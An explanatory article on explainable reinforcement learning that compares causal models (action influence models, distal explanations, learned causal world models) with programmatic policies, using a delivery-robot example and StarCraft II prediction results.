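# Causal and programmatic explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

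## What there is to explain in a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such agents play board and video games, steer simulated cars and control machines. In most recent systems, a neural network picks the action, and it has far too many parameters for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain why an agent acts as it does. Some build a causal model, a set of equations that describes how an action leads to later events and to reward. Others write the agent's decision rule as a program that a person can read.

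### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

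A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may specify one action or give each action a probability. Two functions measure how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum if the agent first takes action a in state s, even if the policy would select a different one, and then follows the policy.

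Suppose a delivery robot has one parcel to deliver, and its battery is either low or full. It can set off or it can charge. With a full battery it always delivers, and earns 10. With a low battery it delivers only if the direct road is open; on half of all days there is a detour, and on those days the robot runs flat on the way and earns nothing. Setting off ends the task either way. Charging costs 1 and fills the battery, and γ is 0.9. Then V(full) is 10, since the best thing to do with a full battery is to set off. With a low battery the two options are worth:

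- Q(low, set off) = 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Q(low, charge) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The best policy therefore charges when the battery is low and sets off when it is full. The second line is an instance of the Bellman optimality equation, on which most learning methods are based in some form. In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

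When the robot charges, the only reward it receives is −1. It charges in order to make a delivery later, and whether that delivery happens depends on what the robot does next. For a robot that would go on charging for ever, the same action in the same state is worth −10. By contrast, a classifier's label for a photograph depends on that photograph, and an explanation can point to the pixels that mattered. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, call reinforcement learning inherently harder to explain than supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They attribute the scarcity of work on explaining it to delayed rewards, to credit assignment (finding out which of many earlier actions earned a reward) and to data points that depend on one another, since each action affects which states the agent meets next. More work has appeared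 since then, with Saulières's review covering more than 250 papers, but these difficulties remain.

The value functions also explain little by themselves. The numbers 8 and 5 rank the robot's options but do not show the role of batteries or detours. Some agents do not compute these values at all. Value-based methods learn Q and pick the action with the highest value, while policy-based methods adjust the policy directly.

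### What people ask, and what they accept as an answer

A person who sees the robot plug itself in may want to know why it charged, why it did not set off, what would have happened if it had set off, what it will do next, what goal it is pursuing, or how it behaves across all the states it may encounter. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another, and much confusion in the field comes from methods that answer a different question from the one the user has.

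Researchers who turned to causal models drew on studies of how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people rarely want the full list of an event's causes. They want one or two, chosen to suit what they already know, and they find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. Above all, they ask why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

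The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition requires a good answer to such a question to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) illustrates this with a program that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and wings are all reasons for the label, but they don't explain why the program did not choose "magpie", since a magpie has them too. A good answer would cite the magpie's white colouring. A contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one, and the explainer can give it without knowing every cause.

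Some philosophers do not accept that contrast is fundamental. Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as the ordinary question "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question takes much more, because it requires a full account of why P happened and another of why Q did not. A full account of why a barn burned down, for example, would have to mention the oxygen in the air. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil, and that people ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. This disagreement matters in practice because users often ask a bare "why?", and a system that gives contrastive answers must then guess the foil or ask for it.

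There is good evidence that people think in this way, though little of it concerns artificial agents. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. Eye-tracking showed their gaze following the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. There is less evidence about what users of computer systems ask than citations suggest. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) credit Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) with finding that "why" and "why not" are the questions people most demand. But that experiment tested how explanations affected people's understanding of a system and did not measure demand. Lim and Dey did examine demand in separate user studies of context-aware applications, and Miller reports that "why not" questions were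 common in those studies.

### Structural causal models

Explaining why the robot did not set off requires a model in which we can change the action and work out the consequences. Structural causal models, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them, allow this with two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables.

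For the robot, let L be 1 on days when the battery starts low and H be 1 on days with a detour. Both are exogenous, and each is 1 on half of all days, independently of the other. Let C be 1 if the robot charges and D be 1 if the parcel arrives. The two equations are:

- C := L
- D := 1 − L × (1 − C) × H

The robot charges exactly when its battery is low, and a delivery fails only if the battery started low, the robot did not charge and there was a detour. The sign := has a direction, so forcing a change in whether the robot charges (C) can alter whether the delivery succeeds (D), but not the other way around.

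We can ask how often the parcel arrives without charging in three ways, each with a different answer. Observing means looking at the days on which the robot did not charge. Its battery was full on all of them, so the parcel arrived 100% of the time. Intervening means preventing the robot from charging on all days, which we model by replacing the first equation with C := 0. The battery is still low on half the days, and half of those have a detour, so the parcel arrives 75% of the time. A counterfactual asks what would have happened on a particular day, such as one on which the robot charged and delivered, if it had not charged. We know from the charging that the battery was low, and we keep that fixed. We can't infer from the delivery whether there was a detour, so the parcel would have arrived with a probability of 50%.

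A log of this robot's days could provide only the first figure, because the robot never sets off on a low battery. The other two require the equations. Following Pearl and Mackenzie's "Ladder of Causation", Miller matches these kinds of reasoning to different questions. Association is enough for "what happened?", but "how?" and "what if?" require intervention, and "why?" requires counterfactuals.

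Halpern and Pearl also use such models to define an actual cause. Roughly, a set of events caused an outcome if the events and the outcome all happened, the outcome would not have happened under some other values of those events, and the set contains nothing unnecessary. On a low-battery day, charging was a cause of the delivery if there was a detour, but not if the road was open, since the parcel would then have arrived anyway. The robot charged for the same reason in both cases, so even in this small model, explaining an action is different from explaining an outcome.

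The table compares the two approaches on the six questions. Here, a program is the robot's policy written as code, such as "if the battery is low, charge; otherwise set off".

| Question | Causal model of actions and their effects | Policy written as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it charge? | Traces charging to a full battery, a delivery and a reward | Shows the condition that held: the battery was low |
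| Why did it not set off? | Compares the effects of the two actions | Shows the condition that failed: the battery was not full |
| What would have happened if it had? | Computes it from the equations | Gives the agent's choice in a different state, but not the consequences |
| What will it do next? | Only indirectly, by inference from effects to choice | The reader runs the code on the current state |
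| What is it pursuing? | Names the rewarded events at the end of the chain | The reader must guess it from the conditions and actions |
| What does it do in general? | Shows what each action does, but not when the agent takes it | The code as a whole is the answer, if it is short enough to take in |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why": "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, and "what for?", which asks for its purpose. A program mostly explains the process behind an agent's behavior, while a causal chain that ends in reward mostly explains its purpose. Madumal and colleagues argue that a policy alone cannot support answers to "why not" questions, because it holds no information about what would have happened otherwise. To support such answers, their action influence model adds the agent's actions to a structural causal model.

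Causal and programmatic explanations both need named variables. Madumal and colleagues' model of a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II has nine state variables and four actions. If an agent's only input is camera images, someone has to define variables such as "battery" first.

### The environment, an imitation or the agent itself

Of the robot's two equations, only the one for C describes this robot. The equation for D describes the world and would hold for any robot with the same battery on the same road. An explanation that uses only the equation for D can show that charging was wise without showing why the robot did it. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their model approximates the causal structure of the environment relative to the agent's actions. Miller similarly distinguishes a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, from an explanation of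 how the decision came about.

An explanation may also describe an imitation of the agent. In distillation, researchers train a simpler policy, often a decision tree, to choose the same actions as a trained network. The tree is a surrogate if the network continues to act and the tree serves only to explain it. If the tree replaces the network, it becomes the agent, and its rules directly determine the actions. Of the works on readable policies that Saulières lists, 54 learn such a policy directly and 34 imitate an opaque one. Among those that use decision trees or programs, 13 learn the policy directly and 22 use imitation.

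Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a surrogate matches what the agent does and why. It is usually measured as the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. This measure leaves out the agent's reasons, and it depends on which states are counted. Suppose the robot's policy network has learned to charge in the evening, when the battery is nearly always low. A surrogate that reads "charge when the battery is low" will agree with the policy on almost every ordinary day, but the two will diverge if the delivery hours change and the battery runs low at other times.

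Simulatability is how well a person can work out a policy's action in a given state from a description of the policy. The network itself is a description with perfect fidelity but almost no simulatability. A one-line rule is easy to simulate whether or not it is true of the agent. A tree with thousands of branches falls in between, because a patient reader can follow any one path but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Some researchers nearly define explainability as simulatability. Qing and colleagues, for example, cite a view of explainability as the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's result. Experimenters test simulatability with task prediction, in which a person or a model must predict what the agent will do next.

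Good predictions do not prove that an explanation is true of the agent. If a robot plugs itself in because it is evening, and its battery is always low by then, someone who believes it is responding to the battery will predict it correctly for months. To find the mistake, that person would have to intervene by filling the battery one evening and seeing whether the robot still plugs itself in.

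## Answering why and why-not questions with an action influence model

In the delivery robot's causal model, charging was a variable with its own equation. Madumal and colleagues instead treat actions as labels on the arrows between variables. For the robot, an arrow labelled "charge" would lead to the battery, and an arrow labelled "set off" would lead from the battery to the delivery, which earns the reward. To explain why the robot charged, a program finds the "charge" arrow and follows the graph from there to the reward.

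A person first draws the graph. A regression algorithm then uses the agent's experience to estimate how strongly the variables affect one another. When a user asks a question, a search through the graph finds the variables to include in the answer.

### The graph and its equations

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two sides build bases and armies and try to destroy each other. The agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines or attack. It needs supply depots to support a larger army and barracks to train marines, and it earns reward by destroying enemy units and buildings.

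Five of the nine variables are enough to follow the method: the number of supply depots (S), the number of barracks (B), the number of the agent's own units (N), and the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed. The arrow into S is labelled "build supply depot", and the arrow into B is labelled "build barracks". Arrows labelled "train marines" run from S and B to N, and arrows labelled "attack" run from N to the two counts of enemy losses. Madumal and colleagues define reward variables as those with no outgoing arrows, so these two counts are reward variables.

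Each variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. For example, one equation describes how N depends on S and B when the agent trains marines. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, describe the action influence model as a set of structural causal models, one for each action, with as many equations as the number of actions multiplied by the number of variables. That would make 36 equations for StarCraft II, but the hand-drawn graph needs fewer because each action has equations only for the variables its arrows point to.

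The person who draws the graph supplies only the arrows and their labels, and regression supplies the numbers. Madumal and colleagues use linear equations for StarCraft II, so the one for N under "train marines" has the form:

- N := w₀ + w₁ × S + w₂ × B

The regression picks the three weights that best fit the states and actions from the agent's training, which the researchers store and replay in batches of 5,000 steps. An agent in training still tries actions that it will later avoid, so these records cover situations that a log of the finished agent would not include, such as the robot setting off on a low battery.

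Madumal and colleagues want the equations to be an approximation that is good enough to explain single decisions, and they accept that the equations "can be wrong but still useful". They consider the assumption of linearity a limitation, and suggest decision trees or Bayesian methods for domains where it fails.

### From a causal chain to an explanation

When a user asks "why did you do A?", the program sets every variable to its current value in the game, an assignment that Madumal and colleagues call the actual instantiation. It then finds the arrows labelled A and follows the graph to the rewards. A complete explanation gives every variable along the way with its value, from the variable that the action changes directly, called the head, to the reward variables. For "why did you build a supply depot?", it consists of S, B, N and the two counts of destroyed enemies.

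Such a list soon becomes too long to be useful. A minimally complete explanation keeps the head, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards. For the supply depot, it drops only B, but in a longer chain it would drop all the variables in the middle. If the agent trains marines, N is both the head and the last variable before the rewards, so the explanation is even shorter.

The choice of what to keep follows work by the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton, who found that goals matter most when people explain actions. An agent's rewards are in a sense its goals, but a reward is only a number, so Madumal and colleagues treat the variables just before the rewards as the long-term goal and the head as the immediate reason for the action. They assume that the user knows nothing about the causal model rather than trying to find out what the user already knows, although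 Miller's survey had stressed that a good explanation depends on it.

Krajna and colleagues call explanations of this kind proactive because they refer to later consequences. If someone asks why a car stopped, a reactive answer is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. A proactive answer adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. An action influence model suits proactive answers because every chain in it runs forward from an action. The conditions that triggered the action do not appear in the chain as such.

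### Why a supply depot and not a barracks

Answering a "why not?" question requires a second pass through the graph. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The program first finds the minimally complete explanation for the depot in the current state. It then finds one for the barracks in a counterfactual instantiation, a state where building a barracks would have been the better choice. The fitted equations provide the values for this state. These values, which Madumal and colleagues call optimal, are only the regression's predictions from the agent's past games.

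A minimally complete contrastive explanation keeps the rewards and the variables whose values differ between the two cases. Madumal and colleagues present this as a computable form of Lipton's difference condition. (Read literally, their formula selects the overlap between the two sets of values, but their description of it makes clear that they mean the differences.) In the example, the number of supply depots differs (S = 1 versus S = 3), and the agent has too few depots for a barracks to be the better choice. A template then turns the result into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

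That sentence leaves out much of what the program computed. It omits the values 1 and 3, so the user learns that depots mattered but not how many would have been enough. The part about the goal does not distinguish the two actions, because the causal chain from a barracks ends in the same destroyed units and buildings. By Lipton's standard, only the mention of supply depots answers the question, and the same words would also answer a plain "why did you build a supply depot?".

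When the search finds several candidate explanations, Madumal and colleagues choose the one in which the current values are furthest from the optimal ones, expecting the most surprising fact to best resolve the user's confusion. Their method does not handle free-form questions. The user picks "why" or "why not" and one of the agent's actions, so the system does not have to guess the foil.

### Predicting the agent's next action

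Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people and also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. Their algorithm uses each equation to predict a variable's value and compares it with the actual value. It then predicts the action attached to the equation with the largest gap. For example, if the equations predict three supply depots and eleven units, but there are actually one depot and ten units, the gap is 2 for depots and 1 for units, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will build a depot.

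The idea is that a trained agent follows a nearly optimal policy and will take whichever action does most to correct the state. Madumal and colleagues describe this as an approximation, and it is also sensitive to units of measurement. Unless the variables share a common scale, a shortage of two depots counts for less than a shortage of five marines, even if depots matter much more to the game.

They tested the predictions on six tasks, over 100 episodes after training. With linear regression, the algorithm predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II and 83.8% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It predicted between 68% and 70% in three other small tasks, and 56.9% in BipedalWalker, where the agent makes a two-legged robot walk. More flexible equations made little difference. Of the three learning methods tested, linear regression was the best in three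 tasks and within six percentage points of the best in the others.

Madumal and colleagues attribute the high score in StarCraft II to its clear causal structure and the low score in BipedalWalker to its continuous actions. The BipedalWalker agent chooses motor commands from a continuous range, but an action influence model needs a finite list of actions to label its arrows.

These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. Random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole, which has two actions, and a quarter of the time in StarCraft II. Always guessing the agent's most common action would be a tougher baseline, but the published results do not include it. If the StarCraft agent chose one action most of the time, 94.7% would be less impressive.

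### How people explain the agent

In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues tried to explain why the agent chose an action, as well as why the action was a good idea. They also suspected that their explanations left out something people would include, so they asked people to write their own.

Thirty participants, recruited online, watched agents play StarCraft II. A third received no explanations, a third received explanations based on states and actions, and a third received explanations from an action influence model. Then, in each of eight rounds, they watched new play, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers broke the participants' 240 explanations into fragments and labelled each fragment by hand with the concept it contained, such as "action", "goal"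 or "causality".

Participants referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game. The third most frequent code was "temporal", which the researchers connect with the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Hilton and other psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In a typical example, a storm enables ice to form by leaving water on the road, and the ice causes someone to slip and have an accident the next day.

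In the follow-up, a "distal action" is the later action that the present one enables. Psychologists usually use "distal" for remote causes in the past, but here it refers to the future.

The evidence for opportunity chains is weaker than the ranking of the codes suggests. Participants had just predicted the agent's next action, which would naturally lead them to write about the future. The "temporal" code also covered remarks about speed, such as one that the agent would want to train marines "right away". Two-thirds of the participants had already seen explanations and may have copied their style. But participants who had seen none also used causal language, so copying cannot account for all of it.

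### The distal explanation model

The distal explanation model keeps the hand-drawn graph and adds two components trained on the agent's behaviour. A decision tree imitates the agent's policy, and a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action.

The researchers train the surrogate tree on stored state-action pairs. To keep explanations short, they allow it no more leaves than the agent has actions, so the StarCraft II tree can contain at most three conditions and the CartPole tree only one. But this limit does not guarantee that each action gets a leaf. If two leaves carry the same action, another action may have none, and the tree then offers no basis for answering "why not?" about it.

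To answer "why did you do A?", the program follows the tree from the root to the leaf for the current state and collects the conditions along the way. It then discards any condition whose variable is not on the causal chain for A. This causal filtering removes conditions that have nothing to do with what the action achieves.

The filter can delete the real reason for an agent's action, a problem that the follow-up does not discuss. If the delivery robot charges because it is evening, a tree that imitates it may learn this rule, but the filter would delete time of day because it is not on the chain from charging to the battery to the delivery. Filtering is safe only if the agent responds to the variables that its actions affect, and a user who suspects a fault in the agent can't assume that it does.

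The program also uses the tree to answer "why not?" questions. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The path to that action in the tree requires at most five units and more than two barracks. To explain why the agent did not build a barracks, the program starts with the condition nearest the leaf and moves the value just past the boundary, changing the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99. The tree then outputs "build barracks". The number of barracks is also on the causal chain for that action, so the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99. The number of barracks is always whole in the game, so 1.99 should be read as "two or fewer".

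The equations in the first model produced a state in which a barracks would supposedly have been better, whereas the program finds a state in which the tree that imitates the agent would have built one. This second counterfactual is closer to the agent's decision, provided the tree is a faithful imitation.

The recurrent network takes the recent sequence of states and actions and outputs the distal action and the reward the agent can expect. It is small, with one hidden layer of ten units. If the agent had a model of the game's rules, a program could look up which actions depend on which. Most reinforcement-learning agents don't, so the network has to estimate these dependencies from records of play.

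The follow-up defines the distal action as the one that depends most on the execution of the current action. However, the network is trained to predict the next action in the causal chain. It can learn from this data which actions tend to follow others, but an action can follow another without depending on it. In StarCraft II, training marines both follows and depends on building a barracks, because the rules forbid training marines without one. For other pairs of actions, the claim that one enables the other relies on the graph. As a safeguard, the program mentions the predicted action only if it appears in the causal chain of the current one.

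The two explanations differ when the agent is training marines and a user asks, "why did you not build a barracks?" The first model's answer is that training marines is more desirable because it adds units, which serve the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The distal answer adds that the number of units is below the optimal 18 and that training marines enables an attack, which gives the user a threshold and a prediction to check.

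The worked examples in the follow-up do not always agree with the definitions. In the last example, the calculation gives an actual value of 10 units and a counterfactual value of 5, but the 18 in the printed sentence comes from neither. In an example about supply depots, filtering keeps the number of barracks, but the printed explanation gives the number of units. These may be slips in writing up the method, but the definitions are a better starting point for reproducing it.

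### How much better the tree predicts

The follow-up repeats the prediction test on the same six tasks, using the tree instead of the causal equations. The table shows the percentage of the agent's actions that each version predicted correctly.

| Task | Variables / actions | Causal equations, linear | Causal equations, best of three methods | Tree with limited leaves | Tree without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
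| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The limited tree did better than the equations in every task, although in LunarLander its lead over the best set of equations was less than one point. The size limit did little harm. In CartPole, a single condition was enough to predict almost 97% of the agent's actions. In StarCraft II, removing the limit lowered the score by 11 points, probably because the larger tree had fitted details of the training data that did not recur.

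These tree predictions don't use the causal graph. Accuracy rose because the researchers stopped inferring the agent's choice from the effects of its actions and began to imitate the choice directly. Later results are consistent with this. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports a baseline in which a plain linear model, trained to predict the action from the state, was right 88.5% of the time in CartPole and 81.3% in LunarLander. Even this simplest form of imitation scored higher than 83.8% and 68.4%, though the comparison is rough because the agents were different.

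The table is therefore evidence that the tree imitates the policy, but it does not test the causal chains. It also includes no accuracy figure for the recurrent network, which supplies the distal action, so support for that part of the explanation has to come from the follow-up's experiment with 90 people.

### What a person has to supply

Both models need named variables, a finite set of actions and a graph that someone has drawn in advance. The six tasks meet these conditions easily, with 3 to 14 variables and no more than 6 listed actions, except for BipedalWalker, whose commands are continuous. The conditions are hard to meet in tasks where hundreds of quantities matter.

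The causal graph is the most criticised requirement. Saulières names the hand-crafted causal model as the shortcoming of the distal approach, and the follow-up paper acknowledges that drawing one by hand may be infeasible in larger domains. Madumal and colleagues had argued that people can specify the direction of cause and effect much more easily than its strength, and that data can show whether they got the direction right. This is a fair defence for a game with known rules and nine variables. It is less convincing where experts disagree about what causes what, and testing the arrows in a graph will not reveal a variable that was left out.

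The graph also has to be free of loops, so it cannot represent some ordinary facts about a game. For example, destroying enemy units protects the agent's own marines, who can then destroy more, but a graph whose chain ends at destroyed units has no arrow for this effect.

The number of actions matters because each action has its own equations. Yu and colleagues point out that fitting these equations requires splitting the data by action. Actions that the agent seldom takes have few examples to learn from, and the data cannot be split this way when actions are continuous.

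Another problem arises when an agent controls many units at once, as in the strategy games Zhang and colleagues consider, where each type of unit can do only a few things. An arrow from the agent's attacking units to the enemy's base would appear in every explanation of an attack, because those units can only attack, and the user would learn little more than from watching the game. A change in the state may also result from many simultaneous actions on both sides, so the arrow can't be labelled with a single action. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II agent avoids this difficulty because it chooses among four broad actions.

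Yu et al. and Zhang et al. have since learned the graph from data instead of drawing it by hand, although Zhang et al. still relied on experts to choose the variables for their strategy game.

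## Learning the causal graph from experience

Yu and colleagues learn the graph's arrows from the agent's own records by testing which quantities at one step affect which quantities at the next, a process called causal discovery. The resulting graph and equations that predict the next state together form a causal world model, which can support the same kinds of explanation as an action influence model.

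### Testing for arrows

One of Yu and colleagues' examples is Build-Marine, a StarCraft II mini-game in which the player has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible and earns a reward of 1 for each. They describe the state with six variables: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and game time. The action is the kind of unit to build next, if any. Each step of play adds a record of the six values before the action, the action, and the six values after it.

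An arrow can run only from an earlier value, or from the action, to a later value. That leaves 7 × 6 = 42 possible arrows, and a program tests each one separately:

- u → v if u still carries information about v once all the other inputs are known

Here u is one of the seven inputs and v is one of the six later values. The program must hold the other inputs fixed because an agent's habits create misleading correlations. If the delivery robot tends to charge in the evening, the time of day will predict a fuller battery one step later. Once the program takes charging into account, the time of day adds nothing to the prediction, so the program draws no arrow from time of day to battery level.

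Time order determines the direction of each arrow. In undated snapshots, a correlation between barracks and marines would be consistent with an arrow in either direction. Varied actions also help separate the effect of charging from the effect of the battery, which passive records of a careful operator might not do. For LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, Yu and colleagues added noise to a trained policy while collecting 150,000 samples.

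The rule provably finds the one correct set of arrows, whatever policy produced the data, under two main assumptions. The later values must be independent of one another once the inputs are fixed, and every independence in the data must come from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence (faithfulness). The proof also depends on the listed variables making up the whole state. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and also assumes that no arrows run within a time step or backwards in time.

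### Chains over several steps

After finding the arrows, the program fits a small neural network to predict each later value from its causes alone. The network also gives each cause a weight that depends on the action. Dropping the causes with low weights leaves a simpler graph for each action. Since all actions share the same networks, the program does not need to split the data by action, and the method also works when actions are continuous.

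To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the learned equations and the agent's policy, then keeps the paths that lead from the action to a reward. In one Build-Marine example, the agent builds supply depots. The full explanation includes each change along the path. Depots immediately rise from 7 to 11 while money falls from 505 to 330. Barracks rise from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three, and marines rise from 0 to 6 after four, for a reward of 6. The short explanation includes only the marines and the reward.

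Unlike the template sentences of Madumal and colleagues, this answer gives amounts and a date, so a user can check it against what happens. It also depends on the agent's later choices. The depots lead to six marines only because the policy goes on to build barracks and train marines.

### How accurate the learned model is

Yu and colleagues measured how well the method recovers arrows using an artificial task with five state variables, four actions and known causes, which they filled with misleading correlations. Their method got 99.3% of the dependencies right. Accuracy was 97.0% when they split the data by action and tested each part separately, and 90.0% when they skipped the tests and relied on the networks' weights alone.

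The errors of the last approach are easy to see in Build-Marine. Without the tests, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots; the tests removed this arrow. The agent always builds more depots as the game goes on, so the explanation without the tests was in effect that there were four depots because game time was 140.

Yu and colleagues do not report how accurately the equations predict the next state, but they give indirect evidence. They used the model to simulate steps for training agents, and compared the learning curves with those of agents trained on denser models that use every input. Returns were very close in all four tasks (CartPole, two versions of LunarLander and Build-Marine), so the sparse graph sacrificed little performance in these tasks, which have between four and seven state variables. Agents learned faster with the model than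 without one in CartPole and in the LunarLander version with discrete actions, and reached higher returns in Build-Marine. In the continuous version of LunarLander, returns were about the same but learning was steadier with the model.

### A hidden cause and a false arrow

Suppose the delivery robot records whether the porch lamp is on when it arrives and whether it hands over the parcel at the next step. It does not record whether anyone is at home. Someone is at home on half of all evenings. The lamp is on for 90% of those evenings and 10% of the others. The robot succeeds 80% of the time when someone is at home and 20% of the time otherwise, when a neighbour may take the parcel. The lamp itself has no effect. Over 100 evenings, the deliveries are:

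| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at home | 36 of 45 | 4 of 5 |
| Nobody at home | 1 of 5 | 9 of 45 |
| All evenings | 37 of 50 (74%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The program has only the bottom row. The lamp comes before the delivery, and no other recorded variable explains the connection, so the program draws an arrow from the lamp to the delivery.

Now suppose the robot can switch the lamp on, and sometimes does so out of a harmless habit left over from training. When a user asks why, the learned causal chain runs from the switch to the lamp, then to the delivery and the reward, so the explanation is that the robot switched on the lamp to make a delivery more likely. A user who believes this might leave the lamp on every evening and expect 74 deliveries in 100, but the robot would still make 50.

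*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that when a hidden variable drives both X and Y, observation alone cannot rule out an arrow from X to Y, but setting X by intervention can. In the example, the success rate on evenings when the robot switches the lamp on at random would be 50%. However, the program has to look at those evenings separately. If they made up a tenth of the records and the program pooled everything, the success rate would be 70% with the lamp on and 26% with it off, and the program would keep the false arrow. Recording whether anyone is at home would also let the program remove the arrow, since the success rate within each of the first two rows is the same with the lamp on or off.

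Hidden causes are common when several agents act at once, because nobody records their intentions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) removes false arrows between events in the same time step, such as one from a switch to a light, by deleting all same-step arrows and keeping the rest. This heuristic would not help with the porch lamp, where the false arrow runs forwards in time. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) guarantees that an agent's transitions reveal the full local graph, but only under the explicit condition that there are no unobserved confounders, meaning hidden common causes.

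### What the agent's experience leaves out

The tests need variation in the data even when every variable is recorded. The delivery robot in the first section charges exactly when its battery is low, so in its records, once either the action or the battery level is known, the other adds no information about what happens next. The test therefore rejects both as causes. The faithfulness assumption excludes this kind of coincidence, but a competent agent with a fixed policy tends to produce it.

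The learned graph can also have gaps where the agent seldom visits the relevant states. In Build-Marine, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more minerals. They attribute this to the agent exploring too little. A user who asked why the agent did not build more workers would get the explanation that workers bring in no income, which makes a possible mistake look sensible. The agent also trained on simulations from the causal model, so the missing arrow may have discouraged it from trying workers.

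In LunarLander, the program found no causes for whether the craft was at rest. Yu and colleagues say that the policy produced too few opportunities to detect them, and conclude that resting is not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a missing arrow in the graph shows only that the data contained no detectable effect, and an agent can pursue an outcome whose causes can't be detected in its recorded behavior.

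One remedy is to disturb the agent on purpose. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added a small random shift to each action of a trained policy before it took effect. Because the shifts are random, no hidden variable can cause them. They then fitted a model with two variables, the total reward and a single cause that summarises the states and actions of a whole episode. They trained the summary so that the small model would respond to the shifts as the full system does. For a certain class of systems, they prove that an exact summary, if there is one, is unique up to scaling and an added constant.

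The method revealed faults in particular agents. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright earned more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over the top late in the episode, and according to the model, more torque in the negative direction would have prevented it. In a simulation of a robot arm playing table tennis, swinging forward too early lowered the reward, and balls towards the outer edge of the table or bouncing near the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this. But small shifts only test behaviour close to what the policy already does, so if an agent never builds workers, they would be unlikely to reveal what workers are for.

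### Choosing the variables

Even when the arrows of the graph are learned, a person still has to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues name this as a weakness of their approach. The StarCraft II interface gives hundreds of variables, too many for their tests, so they picked six. The time their discovery step takes grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the number makes it take about eight times as long.

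Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice in MicroRTS, a small strategy game used for research. Its state is a 16 × 16 map with 27 features per cell, or 6,912 numbers. They replaced these with counts of each type of unit on each side, on the advice of experts. They also describe a procedure for choosing variables in which experts make proposals independently, debate them while watching the same replay clips, and then vote.

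Any omitted variable can be a hidden common cause. For example, unit counts leave out the armies' positions, which could affect losses on both sides. Zhang and colleagues guard against one such cause by including elapsed game time, so that two things that merely happen at the same stage of a game do not appear to cause each other. They still have to assume that their variables include everything relevant.

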